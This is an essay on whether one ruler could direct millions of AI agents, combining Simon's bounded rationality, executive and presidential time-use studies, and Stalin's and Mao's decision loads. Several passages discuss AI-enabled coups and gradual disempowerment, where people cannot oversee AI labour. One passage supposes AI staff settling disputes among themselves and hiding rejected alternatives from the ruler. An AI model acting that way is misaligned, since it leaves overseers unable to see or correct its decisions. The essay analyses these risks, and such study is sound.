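# Span of control and control loss as limits on one ruler directing many AI systems

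## Why rulers delegate, and the claim that AI will free them from it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person dictating each step. If such agents could do the work of officials and soldiers, could one person direct them all? No ruler has managed this with people, because governing a country takes far more hours than one person has. Rulers therefore delegate, which means they let others decide within limits the ruler has set.

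Delegation has drawbacks, which organization theorists describe in terms of span of control and control loss. The span of control is the number of subordinates, human or AI, that one supervisor manages directly. An organization too large for one supervisor's span needs layers of supervisors in between, and each layer adds some control loss, the part of a superior's intentions that subordinates do not carry out. Both stem from the attention bottleneck, the limit on an organization's decisions set by the finite time and thought of the person at the top. AI agents might remove that bottleneck, or they might only change where it occurs.

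### Simon on limited minds

The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of the limits on what the person at the top can decide well, beginning with his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the book's theme to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The two agency heads seemed to agree on what the programme was for, and neither seemed to want the other's territory, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted funds until the last dollar did equal good in each use. They couldn't, because nobody could measure what a dollar did in either. The works official saw a playground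 as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation official saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance.

People mean to choose well, but they have limited knowledge, time and computing power. Simon called this bounded rationality. Unlike the textbook chooser, they can't reliably know every available option, work out what follows from each, or rank all the outcomes on a single scale. So they "satisfice", which means they form some idea of how good an option they can expect, search until they find one at least that good, and stop.

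On this view, organizations exist largely because of those limits. In the lecture, Simon called modern organizations "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a set of lecture notes on the book, quotes his remark that without the limits, administrative theory would consist of a single precept, to pick the option that best achieves your goals. People with bounded rationality need more than that precept. They can divide a decision among specialists and coordinate them through communications and lines of authority.

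On this view, a ministry's staff do the thinking that the minister has no time to do, so "the minister decided" describes most decisions only loosely. Simon held that almost no decision in an organization is the work of one person, even when one person bears the final responsibility. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), a critical essay on the book, reproduces the passage. Anyone who traces how a decision was made will find that many people contributed to it, including some who appear on no organization chart.

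In a 1971 essay on organizations in an information-rich world, Simon narrowed the problem from thought in general to attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length. Simon argued that information uses up attention as a growing population of rabbits uses up lettuce, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the effort a message requires therefore falls on its reader, and making messages easier to produce can leave the reader worse off.

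*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) recounts Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events picked up. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the foreign minister and others who read the dispatches could cope with the larger volume. Simon concluded from such cases that a new computer or office relieves the rest of the organization only if it takes in more information than it gives out, or, in his words, "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". The same rule applies to an AI staff. An agent that reads a thousand cables and writes one page saves the ruler time, but a thousand agents may not if each writes a page for the ruler to read.

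### Subordinates with purposes of their own

Rulers delegate because their attention is scarce, but they often regret it. Economists explain why using the relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, a person or machine that does it on the principal's behalf. The agent has its own interests and usually knows more about the job than the principal does. For example, a provincial governor knows how the harvest went, but the ruler knows only what the governor reported, and the governor's career may depend on that report. Rulers can respond by paying well, punishing, sending inspectors or appointing only people they trust, but each of these remedies takes up some of the attention that delegation was supposed to save.

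Simon had less to offer here. His 1947 book says that employees accept the organization's decisions in return for wages and other inducements, as passages quoted by Simonsen show. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* therefore goes too far in its main complaint, that he took cooperation for granted and gave no reason why members would orient themselves to the organization's goals. Its objection that he paid too little attention to mixed motives and conflicts of interest is stronger. In 1951 Simon also asked why employers and workers so often agree to a relation of authority instead of a contract for particular jobs.

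His answer, which Simon summarised in the Nobel lecture, is based on uncertainty. An employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which letters they are. Both sides therefore do better with an employment contract than with a contract for particular letters. The secretary agrees to follow instructions within some zone of acceptance, so the employer can wait to choose the letters until the need is clear.

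An AI agent that accepted any order from its ruler would be an extreme case of this secretary, with an unlimited zone of acceptance. The ruler would no longer need to bargain with, persuade or reward the agent, but somebody would still have to decide what orders to give it.

### The claim that AI ends the dependence

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) is the best-known statement of the claim that AI could free rulers from relying on other people. Even dictators, it argues, need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out policy, and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. This spreads power, because these people can refuse to cooperate. The paper cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior US justice officials left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and notes that soldiers often refuse to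 help with coups. It argues that advanced AI would remove this constraint by making it technically possible to replace the people rulers rely on with systems loyal to a single person.

They had in mind systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and public administration, well beyond the systems of April 2025. Forethought estimates that if such systems ran as efficiently as the human brain, an AI company could probably afford millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each would work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with roughly 1,800 for an average American worker. They do not expect this workforce to be slavishly loyal by default, since there would be pressure to make it follow the law. But they worry that leaders have the motive and authority to push for such loyalty instead, particularly in a crisis.

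Most of their analysis deals with how someone might seize power, but they also claim that a leader, once in charge, could replace even close allies with AI and act entirely according to his or her own will. Loyalty is not enough to make this possible, because a ruler has never thought about most of what a government does in a day and so has no will about it to carry out. A perfectly loyal official with no instructions on drainage in the eastern provinces must either ask or guess.

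AI might be able to guess well what a ruler wants. In discussing how to write rules for AI systems, Forethought considers training them to "do what I mean", that is, to infer what the author of an instruction intended and act on that. Forethought thinks this is dangerous because it would give so much power to whoever wrote the instructions. That power would attract a ruler. But the ruler would also be delegating a great deal, since the system would be judging what the ruler would have decided, and the ruler would know it had guessed right only in the cases he or she checked.

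*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that states serve their people, to the extent that they do, because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. A government cannot antagonize its security forces or the population they come from too much, and individual police and soldiers can refuse orders. Even totalitarian states need people to staff the security apparatus. The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which relies more on oil or similar income than on taxes and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and provided security, every state could become less accountable in the same way. Rentier states are better evidence for the point about taxes than for the rest of the argument, because oil states still hire human soldiers.

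The two works disagree about who gains. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a leader whom nobody can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people, including rulers, may lose power altogether. Politicians might still make decisions in name while AI systems advise them on what laws to pass, draft those laws, and explain existing law to them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely, and they suggest that reviewing the systems' decisions may itself require more AI. This is a forecast about economies and states in general, but if it holds for a ministry or a regulator, it probably also holds for a dictator, who can oversee only as much as one person can.

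### Labour and attention

Rulers need people's labour, which people can refuse to provide. They also need people's attention to notice things, interpret vague orders, and settle small disputes before they reach anyone important. These two needs are easy to confuse because the same official usually meets both. The claim that AI frees rulers from needing people is about labour and the power to refuse it. Whether AI also frees rulers from needing other people's attention is a separate question.

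A ruler who works sixteen hours a day, every day, spends about 21 million seconds a year governing. That is 21 seconds for each of a million AI agents, or about a fiftieth of a second for each of a billion. The estimates of how many copies a company could run measure the labour available to a ruler, but more copies would not give the ruler more time to direct them.

Of course no ruler would deal with a million agents one by one, and attention is not a single quantity to share out like that. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who discussed Simon's essay in 1971, broke it into a chain of operations, which Caulfield lists. You have to recognize that something deserves notice, keep track of it, work out what it resembles, choose a response, carry the response out, and learn from the result. AI could take over some links in the chain and leave others alone. For a ruler, the work that uses attention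 comes down to roughly five tasks:

- Saying what is wanted. An order covers the cases its author thought of, and somebody has to fill in the rest. Laws, norms and instructions also conflict, which is one reason Forethought gives for thinking that correct behaviour will be hard to specify for AI systems.
- Learning what is happening. More detail does not always help. Martin Shubik, an economist who spoke alongside Simon and Deutsch, pointed out that one can easily swindle unwary shareholders by sending them full accounts that they do not understand, as Caulfield quotes him.
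- Settling conflicts between subordinates.
- Approving the actions that a ruler does not want anyone else to take alone, such as starting a war or dismissing a general. Each of these waits until the ruler gets to it.
- Checking whether subordinates did what they were told, and whether their reports are true.

Loyal AI would plainly lighten the last of these. Rulers do much of their checking to guard against officials who lie or plot, and an agent with no career or faction gives them less reason to check, though an honest agent can still be wrong. It is less obvious that loyalty would help with conflicts. The two officials in Milwaukee were not disloyal, and as far as Simon could tell, they agreed on the goal. They fell out because the goal left open how to weigh grass against play leaders, and each saw the problem from his own post. Two AI agents serving the same ruler, one in charge of the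 army's budget and the other of the railways', could end up in the same position. Copies of one model might see things more alike than the two officials did, which would help, but they would still lack the ruler's decision on how to weigh one budget against the other.

One possible answer to the opening question is that AI removes the bottleneck. An AI staff could follow Simon's rule by reading everything and passing on very little. It could settle disputes by predicting the ruler's judgment, and some agents could check others. Training strengthens the case. Simonsen quotes Simon's point that training prepares people to reach satisfactory decisions without constant supervision. A human organization has to train each recruit, but an AI developer can train one system and copy it. A ruler might explain his or her aims once, at length, and have a billion subordinates who all understood them.

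The other answer is that AI moves the bottleneck. Each of those forms of relief is itself delegation. An AI staff that condenses a thousand cables to a page decides which matters are worth the ruler's attention. Deutsch worried about this in human organizations, and wanted some redundancy in them so that no single bottleneck could eliminate information that mattered. A larger workforce also does more, so it meets more cases that its instructions do not cover. The ruler would spend the hours once used to manage ministers on writing instructions, ruling on disputes and checking the inspectors' work, or would skip these tasks and leave the systems to govern.

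If AI removes the bottleneck, a ruler can keep adding agents without having more to read or sign, and the agents will still act as the ruler would have chosen. If AI only moves the bottleneck, the extra load will appear somewhere, perhaps as a queue of actions awaiting approval or as decisions the ruler learns of only afterwards.

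## How many hours a leader has: time-use studies of executives and heads of government

The ruler imagined earlier, working sixteen hours every day, would work 5,840 hours a year. The heads of large companies, whose time researchers have measured closely, work little more than half as many hours and spend most of their working time with other people. US presidents seem to work longer than these executives, though how much longer depends on what counts as work.

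### Chief executives

The most detailed of these studies is *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), by Porter and Nohria, two professors at Harvard Business School. They followed 27 chief executives, whose companies had average revenue of $13.1 billion, for thirteen weeks each. Each executive's assistant logged the boss's time in 15-minute units, day and night, and regularly checked the entries with him or her. This produced nearly 60,000 hours of records, including sleep and weekends.

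On average the executives worked 62.5 hours a week. They spent 72% of that time in meetings, about 37 a week, and the other 28% alone. Porter and Nohria found that 61% of the working time was face to face, 24% went on electronic communication, and 15% on phone calls and written correspondence. The executives worked 9.7 hours on a weekday and 3.9 on a weekend day, which adds up to about 56 hours a week at most, so the 62.5 hours probably include commuting and travel.

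All 27 executives came from a workshop that Harvard runs for newly appointed heads of large companies, so they were not a random sample. A new chief executive may hold more meetings than an established one because they have more people to get to know. Individual executives also differed widely from the averages, with one spending 10% of working time alone and another 48%.

In the classic earlier study, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg watched five chief executives for a week each in the late 1960s. They ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a technology company and a consumer goods manufacturer. His 1970 article, *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work*, sets out the method and the main tables, and the five executives became the basis of his 1973 book, *The Nature of Managerial Work*. He recorded 202 hours of work, of which scheduled meetings took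 59% and desk work 22%. Half of the activities lasted less than nine minutes. One two-person meeting covered fifteen topics in eighteen minutes.

Mintzberg observed managers directly because he distrusted diaries. A diary can show that a manager spent 53 minutes with a supplier in the board room, but not why they met. Whoever designs the diary form also has to choose the list of activities beforehand, and so learns only how managers divide their time among them. Direct observation limited his sample to five people, which is very few. *Mintzberg was Right!*, a later replication that followed four top managers for a week each, supported his findings in all important respects.

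Mintzberg's executives worked 40.4 hours a week, and Porter and Nohria's worked 62.5. Bloomberg Opinion took the difference as a sign that the job has grown. It probably has, since broader surveys also show white-collar hours in the US rising since the 1970s. But Mintzberg's figure leaves out 18 hours of travel to outside meetings, so if Porter and Nohria's total includes travel, the true gap is smaller than 22 hours.

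Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) studied many more executives in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, collecting one-week diaries from 1,114 heads of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their staff phoned each executive or a personal assistant in the morning to ask about the day's plans, and again in the evening to ask what had happened. They drew firms at random from a commercial database, but only 17% of the eligible ones took part. The median participating firm had 300 employees, and most were far smaller than Porter and Nohria's.

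These executives logged about 50 hours a week and spent 70% of their time interacting with others. This share is close to Porter and Nohria's 72%, but it includes phone calls and e-mail as well as meetings. They spent the other 30% on activities such as preparation and travel between meetings. Emergencies took only 4% of their time, and they cancelled just under 10% of what they had planned. Porter and Nohria's executives spent 36% of their time reacting to events, a much broader category that included any issue that came up, such as a colleague leaving a meeting looking upset.

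### Whether the way leaders use time makes a difference

Bandiera and colleagues studied whether executives who spend their time differently get different results. They used a machine-learning algorithm to sort the diaries by which activities tended to occur together, and found two patterns. Executives they called "managers" met people one at a time, often production staff or suppliers, while "leaders" met several senior people from different departments at once. They gave each executive a score between the two. Among firms with similar labour and capital, a score one standard deviation closer to the "leader" end was associated with 7% higher sales.

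Bandiera and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is only because better firms need that kind of boss. A firm's performance before an appointment did not predict which kind of boss it would get, and firms that hired a "leader" became more productive afterwards, though it took about three years.

That still isn't evidence that a chief executive could improve a company by copying a leader's calendar, because nobody assigned calendars at random and the "leaders" may have had charisma or vision that the diaries could not record. In the model that best fit the data, some firms do better with managers and others with leaders, and 17% of firms had the wrong kind.

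A companion paper by Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, *Managing the Family Firm*, found that executives from the owning family worked 9% fewer hours than hired ones, and that longer hours correlated with better performance. The paper used the weather and sporting events to study why the hours differed, and concluded that family executives valued leisure more or were freer to take it. It does not measure what one more hour of a given leader's time would achieve.

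### Presidents

Heads of government are harder to study. Beckmann and Kaminski (2023) note in *Speaking, Thinking, and Being President* that research on how US presidents manage their time is rare because so much of the work happens out of public view. But presidents leave unusually full records. White House staff, the Secret Service and telephone operators log what the president does, and the National Archives combines the logs into a daily diary.

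The political scientist Terry Sullivan has used these diaries to study the first hundred days of presidents from Eisenhower to George W. Bush. Sullivan (2020) reports in *The President's Work in 100 Days* that presidents since Lyndon Johnson have averaged fourteen and a half hours a day, seven days a week. Family and friends took up 15.5% of that time, which leaves about 86 hours a week.

Eisenhower and Kennedy averaged only ten hours a day. Sullivan treats the later increase as a real change in the job, but better record-keeping may account for part of it. Roll Call (2018) notes that presidential records differ in kind and detail, and that Truman's diary has few entries for the time after he left the office. The definition of work affects the totals even more. In Sullivan's data, Bill Clinton's days averaged more than seventeen hours, but a study by Clinton's own White House, described in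 The Conversation, put his working week at 50 hours, with 35% of it for phone calls, office work and thinking.

A schedule can also be a poor record of what a president does. During Donald Trump's first term, someone in the White House leaked about three months of his private schedules to the news site Axios. Paste's *Donald Trump Whiles Away Nearly Two-Thirds of His Schedule* reported that about 297 of the 503 hours they covered were unstructured "Executive Time", and 77 were for meetings on policy, legislation and similar subjects. The schedules do not show how much of the unstructured time he spent working.

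Scholars disagree about how much choice presidents have in how they spend their time. Sullivan found that presidents divided their time among their duties in much the same way, even when they had promised to differ from their predecessors. *The president's day managing time in the Oval Office* (Beckmann 2024) covers nearly 40,000 activities on nearly 2,000 days between 1961 and 2008, and concludes that presidents have broad discretion and use their time in distinctive ways. Both could be partly right. Sullivan looked only at the first hundred days, when a new president may have less room to choose, and two presidents can give the same share of the week to diplomacy while working very differently.

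All this evidence comes from one country. It may not apply to a prime minister who has to answer questions in parliament, and it applies even less well to a dictator. The presidents Sullivan studied spent about 9% of their day on relations with Congress and 2% on party leadership, and a ruler with no real legislature could drop much of that. Other records exist for dictators, such as the log of visitors to Stalin's office.

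### What happens when a leader gets more help

The White House also offers a rough test of whether more staff give a leader more time, because its staff has varied in size and structure. Sullivan found that a larger staff did not change the length of the president's day, but presidents with more staff spent less time coordinating the White House and the executive agencies and more on central duties such as diplomacy. They also consulted more people and had less time alone and less personal time.

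The president also spent more time managing the White House's own decisions, and less on diplomacy and military command, when senior advisers worked as equals instead of in a hierarchy. Sullivan attributes this to the president being drawn into settling disputes among advisers. The two officials in Milwaukee created the same task for whoever was above them.

*Do White House Chiefs of Staff “manage up”?* considered three ways a chief of staff might help a president: taking work off the president, making the work more efficient, and steering the president towards some tasks and away from others. The study compared nine presidencies and 21 chiefs over 48 years, and found that the chiefs had little detectable effect on how long presidents worked, how densely they packed the day, or what they did in it.

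These two results count against assuming that hours saved on one task become free hours, since at the White House other work filled them. Neither proves that an AI staff would fail to free up time. Nine presidents are a small sample, and human staff have their own reasons to want time with the president, which an AI staff might lack.

Leaders can't do much to lengthen their working day either. Sullivan found that when presidents temporarily worked longer, they took off twice that extra time over the next three days.

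### An attention budget

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many decisions one person can make. Porter and Nohria's average of 62.5 hours a week comes to 3,125 hours over a year of 50 working weeks. The 28% spent outside meetings is 875 hours. A leader who used all of that time for decisions, at ten minutes each, could make 5,250 a year, or 105 a week.

Ten minutes is a plausible guess, since most of the activities Mintzberg recorded were short. Leaders can go much faster. One of his executives got through 132 pieces of mail in under four hours, but less than two minutes each leaves time for little more than reading a recommendation and accepting it. The table shows how much the total changes under different assumptions. Its last row uses the 86 hours a week left in Sullivan's presidential diaries after personal time.

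| Time spent on decisions | Hours a year | Minutes per decision | Decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, time outside meetings | 875 | 10 | 5,250 |
| Chief executive, time outside meetings | 875 | 2 | 26,250 |
| Chief executive, all working time | 3,125 | 10 | 18,750 |
| President, all working time | 4,300 | 10 | 25,800 |

The first row leaves out the many decisions that leaders make in meetings. In other ways it overstates the time available, because much of the executives' time alone went on e-mail, and 59% of that time alone came in blocks of an hour or less. Only 18% came in blocks of two hours or more, which leaves about 158 hours a year for anything that needs long thought. Porter and Nohria, who studied company executives rather than heads of government, say that chief executives cannot make, or even ratify, most of their companies' decisions.

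### Which hours AI could give back

AI could most obviously save a leader time on reading and drafting. Electronic communication took 24% of the executives' time, or 750 hours a year. Tom Gentile, who ran the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems, spent 137 hours on e-mail in thirteen weeks, more than half of his unscheduled time. Porter and Nohria think most of the e-mail that chief executives receive concerns matters that needn't involve them, and they recommend that an assistant filter it. An AI agent could do that and draft many of the replies. Most of the e-mail hours probably fall within the 875 hours a year that executives spend outside meetings, so saving them would add little to the budget, but it would make the budget's first row more realistic.

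AI could also shorten some meetings. Reviews of departments and business units took a quarter of the executives' time, and part of any review involves finding out what the numbers are, though the leader would still have to judge them.

Other meetings exist because people want the leader there in person. Porter and Nohria observe that every group connected with a company wants direct contact with the person at the top, and that employees take the leader's presence as a signal of what matters. Their executives spent another quarter of their time in meetings that focused on building relationships. In Mintzberg's study, ceremony took 12% of the time spent in contact with others, such as when a chief executive presents a plaque to an employee retiring after thirty years. An AI agent could write the speech, but the employee presumably wants the chief executive to present the plaque. In a passage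 quoted by OpenStax, Mintzberg describes contacts like these as the manager's work rather than interruptions to it.

An AI assistant would therefore do little to shorten this part of the week, but replacing the people with AI might. If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would have fewer people to reassure, reward and win over. Chief executives have to do these things partly because, as Porter and Nohria note, they can't overturn their subordinates' decisions very often or make changes quickly without support. AI agents that needed no persuading would remove that reason for meeting.

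A ruler with an AI staff would still need to learn what was happening and say what to do about it, even if both took less time. In Mintzberg's data, executives spent 40% of their contact time passing on and reviewing information, and another 21% on strategy and negotiation.

If AI took over everything except decisions, which is a generous assumption, the chief executive could spend all 3,125 hours on them. The number of decisions would then rise from 5,250 to 18,750 a year, less than a fourfold increase. One ruling can settle the same question for many agents, so the number of agents a ruler can direct in those hours depends mainly on how many different questions the agents have to bring to the ruler.

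## What happened when Stalin and Mao tried to decide everything

Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union until his death in 1953, and Mao Zedong, who ruled China from 1949 to 1976, tried harder than most rulers to have the last word on what their governments did, but both ended up delegating a great deal. A chief executive who spends ten minutes on each decision has time outside meetings for about 5,250 decisions a year. A committee headed by Stalin made nearly 4,000 in its busiest year, and he had much other work to do. The evidence on Stalin is much better than the evidence on Mao, because historians gained access to the Soviet archives in the 1990s and can count Stalin's decisions and meetings.

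### The Politburo's agenda

The highest authority in the Soviet Union was the Politburo, a committee of about ten Communist Party leaders. In 1934 Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's deputies, told a party congress that it was "the organ of operational leadership for all branches of socialist construction". Siegelbaum, in *The Politbiuro in the 1930s*, quotes the speech and adds that the Politburo settled minor questions as well as major ones. So the leaders ran everything from the top deliberately, and said openly that this was the Politburo's job.

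The historian Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, counted the decisions issued in the Politburo's name. There were 1,658 in 1925 and 3,945 in 1934, the highest total for any year from 1919 to 1952. Over the same nine years, the number of formal meetings fell from 54 to 18 a year, and the Politburo held none between 1941 and 1944. Members instead voted on papers that party staff circulated, and about nine in ten of the 1934 decisions passed this way.

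Even the formal meetings involved little deliberation. Every item came to the Politburo with a draft decision attached, often from the state agency concerned. Members could accept the draft, drop it, postpone it, or send it to a small commission, which returned a rewritten version in about five days. *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives* (Gregory, 2003) describes a meeting on 5 March 1932 with 69 participants and 171 points on the agenda. If it lasted eight hours, each point got an average of less than three minutes.

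Wheatcroft's totals therefore mostly count approvals of other people's drafts, and don't show how many of those drafts Stalin read. The table lists them alongside the hours Stalin spent with visitors in his Kremlin office, which Wheatcroft took from the office registers.

| Year | Politburo decisions | Formal meetings | Hours with visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 1,658 | 54 | no figure |
| 1931 | 3,878 | 57 | 407 |
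| 1934 | 3,945 | 18 | 501 |
| 1937 | 3,425 | 6 | 828 |
| 1942 | 1,211 | 0 | 1,009 |
| 1951 | 3,214 | 0 | 94 |
| 1952 | 1,785 | 0 | 73 |

### Hours in Stalin's office

Between 1930 and 1953 Stalin received about 2,800 people in his office, for about 10,800 hours in all. Most of them came rarely. Vyacheslav Molotov, who became head of the government in December 1930, was there for 8,169 of those hours, more than three quarters. The next most frequent visitor, Georgy Malenkov, was there for a third. Wheatcroft concludes that Stalin preferred to work in small groups he chose himself, and that for most of his rule he made decisions in a fairly collegial way.

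Historians give conflicting figures for the time Stalin spent in meetings in 1934. Wheatcroft gives 501 hours, while Gregory puts Stalin's private meetings at about 1,700 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour days. Gregory's figure probably counts the same hours more than once. He took it from a book by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, which lists individuals' visits and how long they lasted. Stalin usually saw people in groups, so adding up the visitors' hours gives a much larger total than the time he spent himself.

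Adding up Wheatcroft's data this way gives almost the same result. The eight most frequent visitors of 1934 each attended between 16% and 68% of the meeting time. Their shares sum to 344%, and 344% of 501 hours is about 1,720 hours. The lower figure is therefore probably right for Stalin's own time.

That number is surprisingly small compared with the about 2,250 hours a year that the chief executives Porter and Nohria studied spent in meetings. But the registers cover only one room. They leave out formal Politburo sessions, the time Stalin spent reading, and his holidays, which took up 94 days of 1934 and during which he kept governing by letter.

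### The dictator's curse

Much of what Stalin read concerned small matters. Gregory found letters in which Stalin ordered officials shot or cut investment. Often in the same letters, he considered whether a bridge should have one lane or two, who should get a Ford car, and what to call a square in Moscow. Colleagues asked him to check poems for ideological purity. His fellow leaders also had trouble separating large matters from small. Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders* describes the Politburo discussing at length whether a Soviet car should be based on a Buick or a Ford.

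A letter from Kaganovich to Stalin shows the routine, though it covers only the events he thought important enough to report. On 30 August 1931 Kaganovich attended a Politburo meeting on foreign trade, oil transport and state purchases of potatoes, vegetables, beef and chicken. The members decided to buy an oil tanker and discussed the foreign minister's failure to get permission for an interview. The next day Kaganovich dealt with a shortage of railway ties and arranged to move tractors from agriculture to the timber industry, subject to Stalin's approval. He then oversaw the creation of a commission to plan grain shipments from 34 regions, all of which lobbied over their share.

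Almost every such letter from Kaganovich set out options and asked for Stalin's opinion. On 13 September 1933 Stalin lost his temper. He refused to read drafts about educational establishments, complained that the paperwork was "piling up to my chest", and told his colleagues to decide for themselves. A few weeks later he berated them for distributing tractors in a way he had not ordered.

Gregory calls this problem the dictator's curse. Stalin could decide anything, but he could hardly blame his closest colleagues for decisions they hadn't made, so they had reason to decide as little as possible. They passed both trivial and important questions up to him, and he could not easily tell them apart.

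Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, add a cause that has less to do with blame. Officials at every level knew that anyone above them could revise their decisions. They had little reason to make decisions that might soon be changed, so they tended to refer even trivial questions upward.

Standing rules would have let officials settle routine cases without asking, but Stalin did not want to be bound by them, and his circle valued being able to move resources at short notice. The circle issued new guidelines for each annual or quarterly plan and then kept changing the plans. Researchers who searched the ministries' archives found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939. At a meeting of ministers in December 1946, the aviation minister complained that having one plan would be better than changing it twenty times.

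The leaders had less control than the volume of paperwork suggests. Stalin could stop the Great Terror, the mass arrests and executions of 1937 and 1938, with a single memorandum, but he could not run an economy that way. Gregory found that the Politburo consistently set only two economic targets, for grain collections and for the money each agency could invest. Its many other instructions, on matters such as steel, peat and truck designs, had little practical meaning. Once a ministry had its investment money, it was largely free to spend it on approved projects, many of which had no cost estimates. Producers made most decisions about who got what.

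Gregory and Harrison describe the result as a "nested dictatorship", in which each official was a small dictator to those below him and could be overruled from above. This was delegation without limits anyone could rely on. A factory director could do a great deal without permission, but he couldn't know which of his choices somebody in Moscow would later reverse or punish.

### Stalin's deputies, in war and after

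Some delegation was deliberate. In January 1930 the party's Central Committee, the larger body that formally elected the Politburo, had a staff of only 375, according to Gregory. The Politburo therefore let others act in its name. In 1934, for example, Stalin empowered a commission on gold reserves to take any measures it thought necessary to increase them. By the late 1930s, temporary groups of five or six Politburo members were making the most important decisions.

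The war forced Stalin to choose where to spend his attention. His office hours peaked at 1,009 in 1942, when he took no holiday and received visitors on 231 days, for an average of more than four hours a day. Wheatcroft found that the military's share of participation in the meetings rose from 12% in 1937 to 41% in 1944. The share of the civilian government's leaders fell from 46% in 1939 to 27% in 1943, even counting Molotov. Stalin was seeing less of the people who ran the civilian economy, so they presumably decided more by themselves.

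The number of Politburo decisions also fell, from 3,301 in 1940 to 908 in 1944. But the State Defence Committee, a small war cabinet that Stalin chaired, had effectively taken over the Politburo's work, so the drop is weak evidence of how much Stalin had to decide.

After 1945 the Politburo's workload recovered, but Stalin's working hours did not. In 1951 the Politburo issued 3,214 decisions, while Stalin spent only 94 hours with visitors in his office and 154 days on holiday. Even if those meetings had covered nothing else, each decision would have got less than two minutes. Malenkov was present for 97% of that time. Wheatcroft concludes that the ageing Stalin increasingly left Malenkov and a few others, including the former security chief Lavrenty Beria, to run things in his absence. Stalin grew unhappy about depending on them and began to make erratic decisions.

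Gregory and Harrison see more continuity. From the 1930s until his death, they write, Stalin made decisions alone or with small groups he chose himself. Citing Gorlizki and Khlevniuk's *Cold Peace*, a history of Stalin's last years, they add that he required every Politburo member to approve his decisions after he had made them. This made his colleagues share responsibility for the decisions but did not help him make them.

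Stalin disliked being overloaded, but he also disliked having his subordinates settle disputes without him. Gregory quotes his praise of Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of the planning agency Gosplan, for bringing disagreements to him openly. Stalin complained that the others agreed on an answer among themselves before coming to him. They knew he could not follow everything, he said, and they wanted to turn him into "a rubber stamp". In 1947 Voznesensky and others had persuaded him to raise a planned limit on investment from 40 billion roubles to 55 billion. Voznesensky's colleagues later turned Stalin against him, and Stalin had him shot.

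His complaint would also apply to a very capable staff of AI agents. If they settled everything among themselves and brought the ruler a single recommendation, they would save him time, but he would learn little about the alternatives they had rejected. Bringing him every disagreement would overload him with paperwork again. Stalin wanted to see only the disputes that mattered, and he had no reliable way to do that.

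### Mao's rule about documents

Mao (1953) declared in *Liu Shao-chi and Yang Shang-kun Criticized for Breach of Discipline* that any document or telegram sent in the Central Committee's name was invalid unless he had gone over it. In the note, dated 19 May, he complained that colleagues had several times issued resolutions he had not seen. He asked them to check everything sent out between the previous August and early May and tell him how many documents he had missed. He excluded documents issued while he was travelling or ill, so business had evidently gone on without him at those times.

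In *Central Documents and Politburo Politics in China*, the political scientist Lieberthal (1978) found no record that Mao ever cancelled the rule, and good evidence that it still applied thirteen years later. In February 1966 Peng Zhen, one of the most powerful men in the party, travelled from Beijing to Wuchang to get Mao's consent before circulating a report.

The rule probably didn't take up much of Mao's time. Lieberthal had no totals for the 1950s, but from 1972 the party usually issued only about three of these central documents a month. It issued many more during the Cultural Revolution, the mass political campaign Mao launched in 1966, because other channels of command broke down and central documents had to replace them. By 22 December 1967, that year's numbering had reached 396. Even that is only about a tenth of the number of decisions the Politburo in Moscow made in 1934, though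 one central document could cover a whole campaign, while one Soviet decision might concern a few trucks.

Even by reading every central document, Mao could not see most of what the government did. The State Council, China's cabinet, had its own series of documents, typically far longer, and so did each ministry. Leaders could sometimes use these channels to bypass Mao. Local officials also had room for judgment, because most central documents were either instructions to follow in spirit and adapt to local conditions or simply material for reference.

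Mao's approval carried such authority that other leaders tried to get it by stealth. According to an official account published after his fall, the radical politician Yao Wenyuan had a warning against "empiricism" added to a news agency's draft guidance in 1975, hoping that Mao would approve the text and so back a campaign against practical-minded officials. Mao noticed the phrase and changed it. Red Guards, the young activists of the Cultural Revolution, claimed that in 1966 Peng Zhen had shown Mao a misleading summary of a report instead of the report itself. They were attacking Peng at the time, so their claim is unreliable, but it illustrates how a rule that the ruler must see everything can fail. A ruler short of time may accept a summary, and then has approved only what the summary contained.

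### How much Mao delegated

Mao's involvement in daily business varied widely. Teiwes, in *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao*, argues that until 1957 he delegated much of his authority but kept the most important powers. He was content to leave the economy to the premier, Zhou Enlai, and to Chen Yun, another senior leader. In 1958 he took back control, blaming their moderate policies for disappointing results. He denied Zhou the right to speak on the economy and gave the work of Zhou's officials to the party apparatus under Deng Xiaoping.

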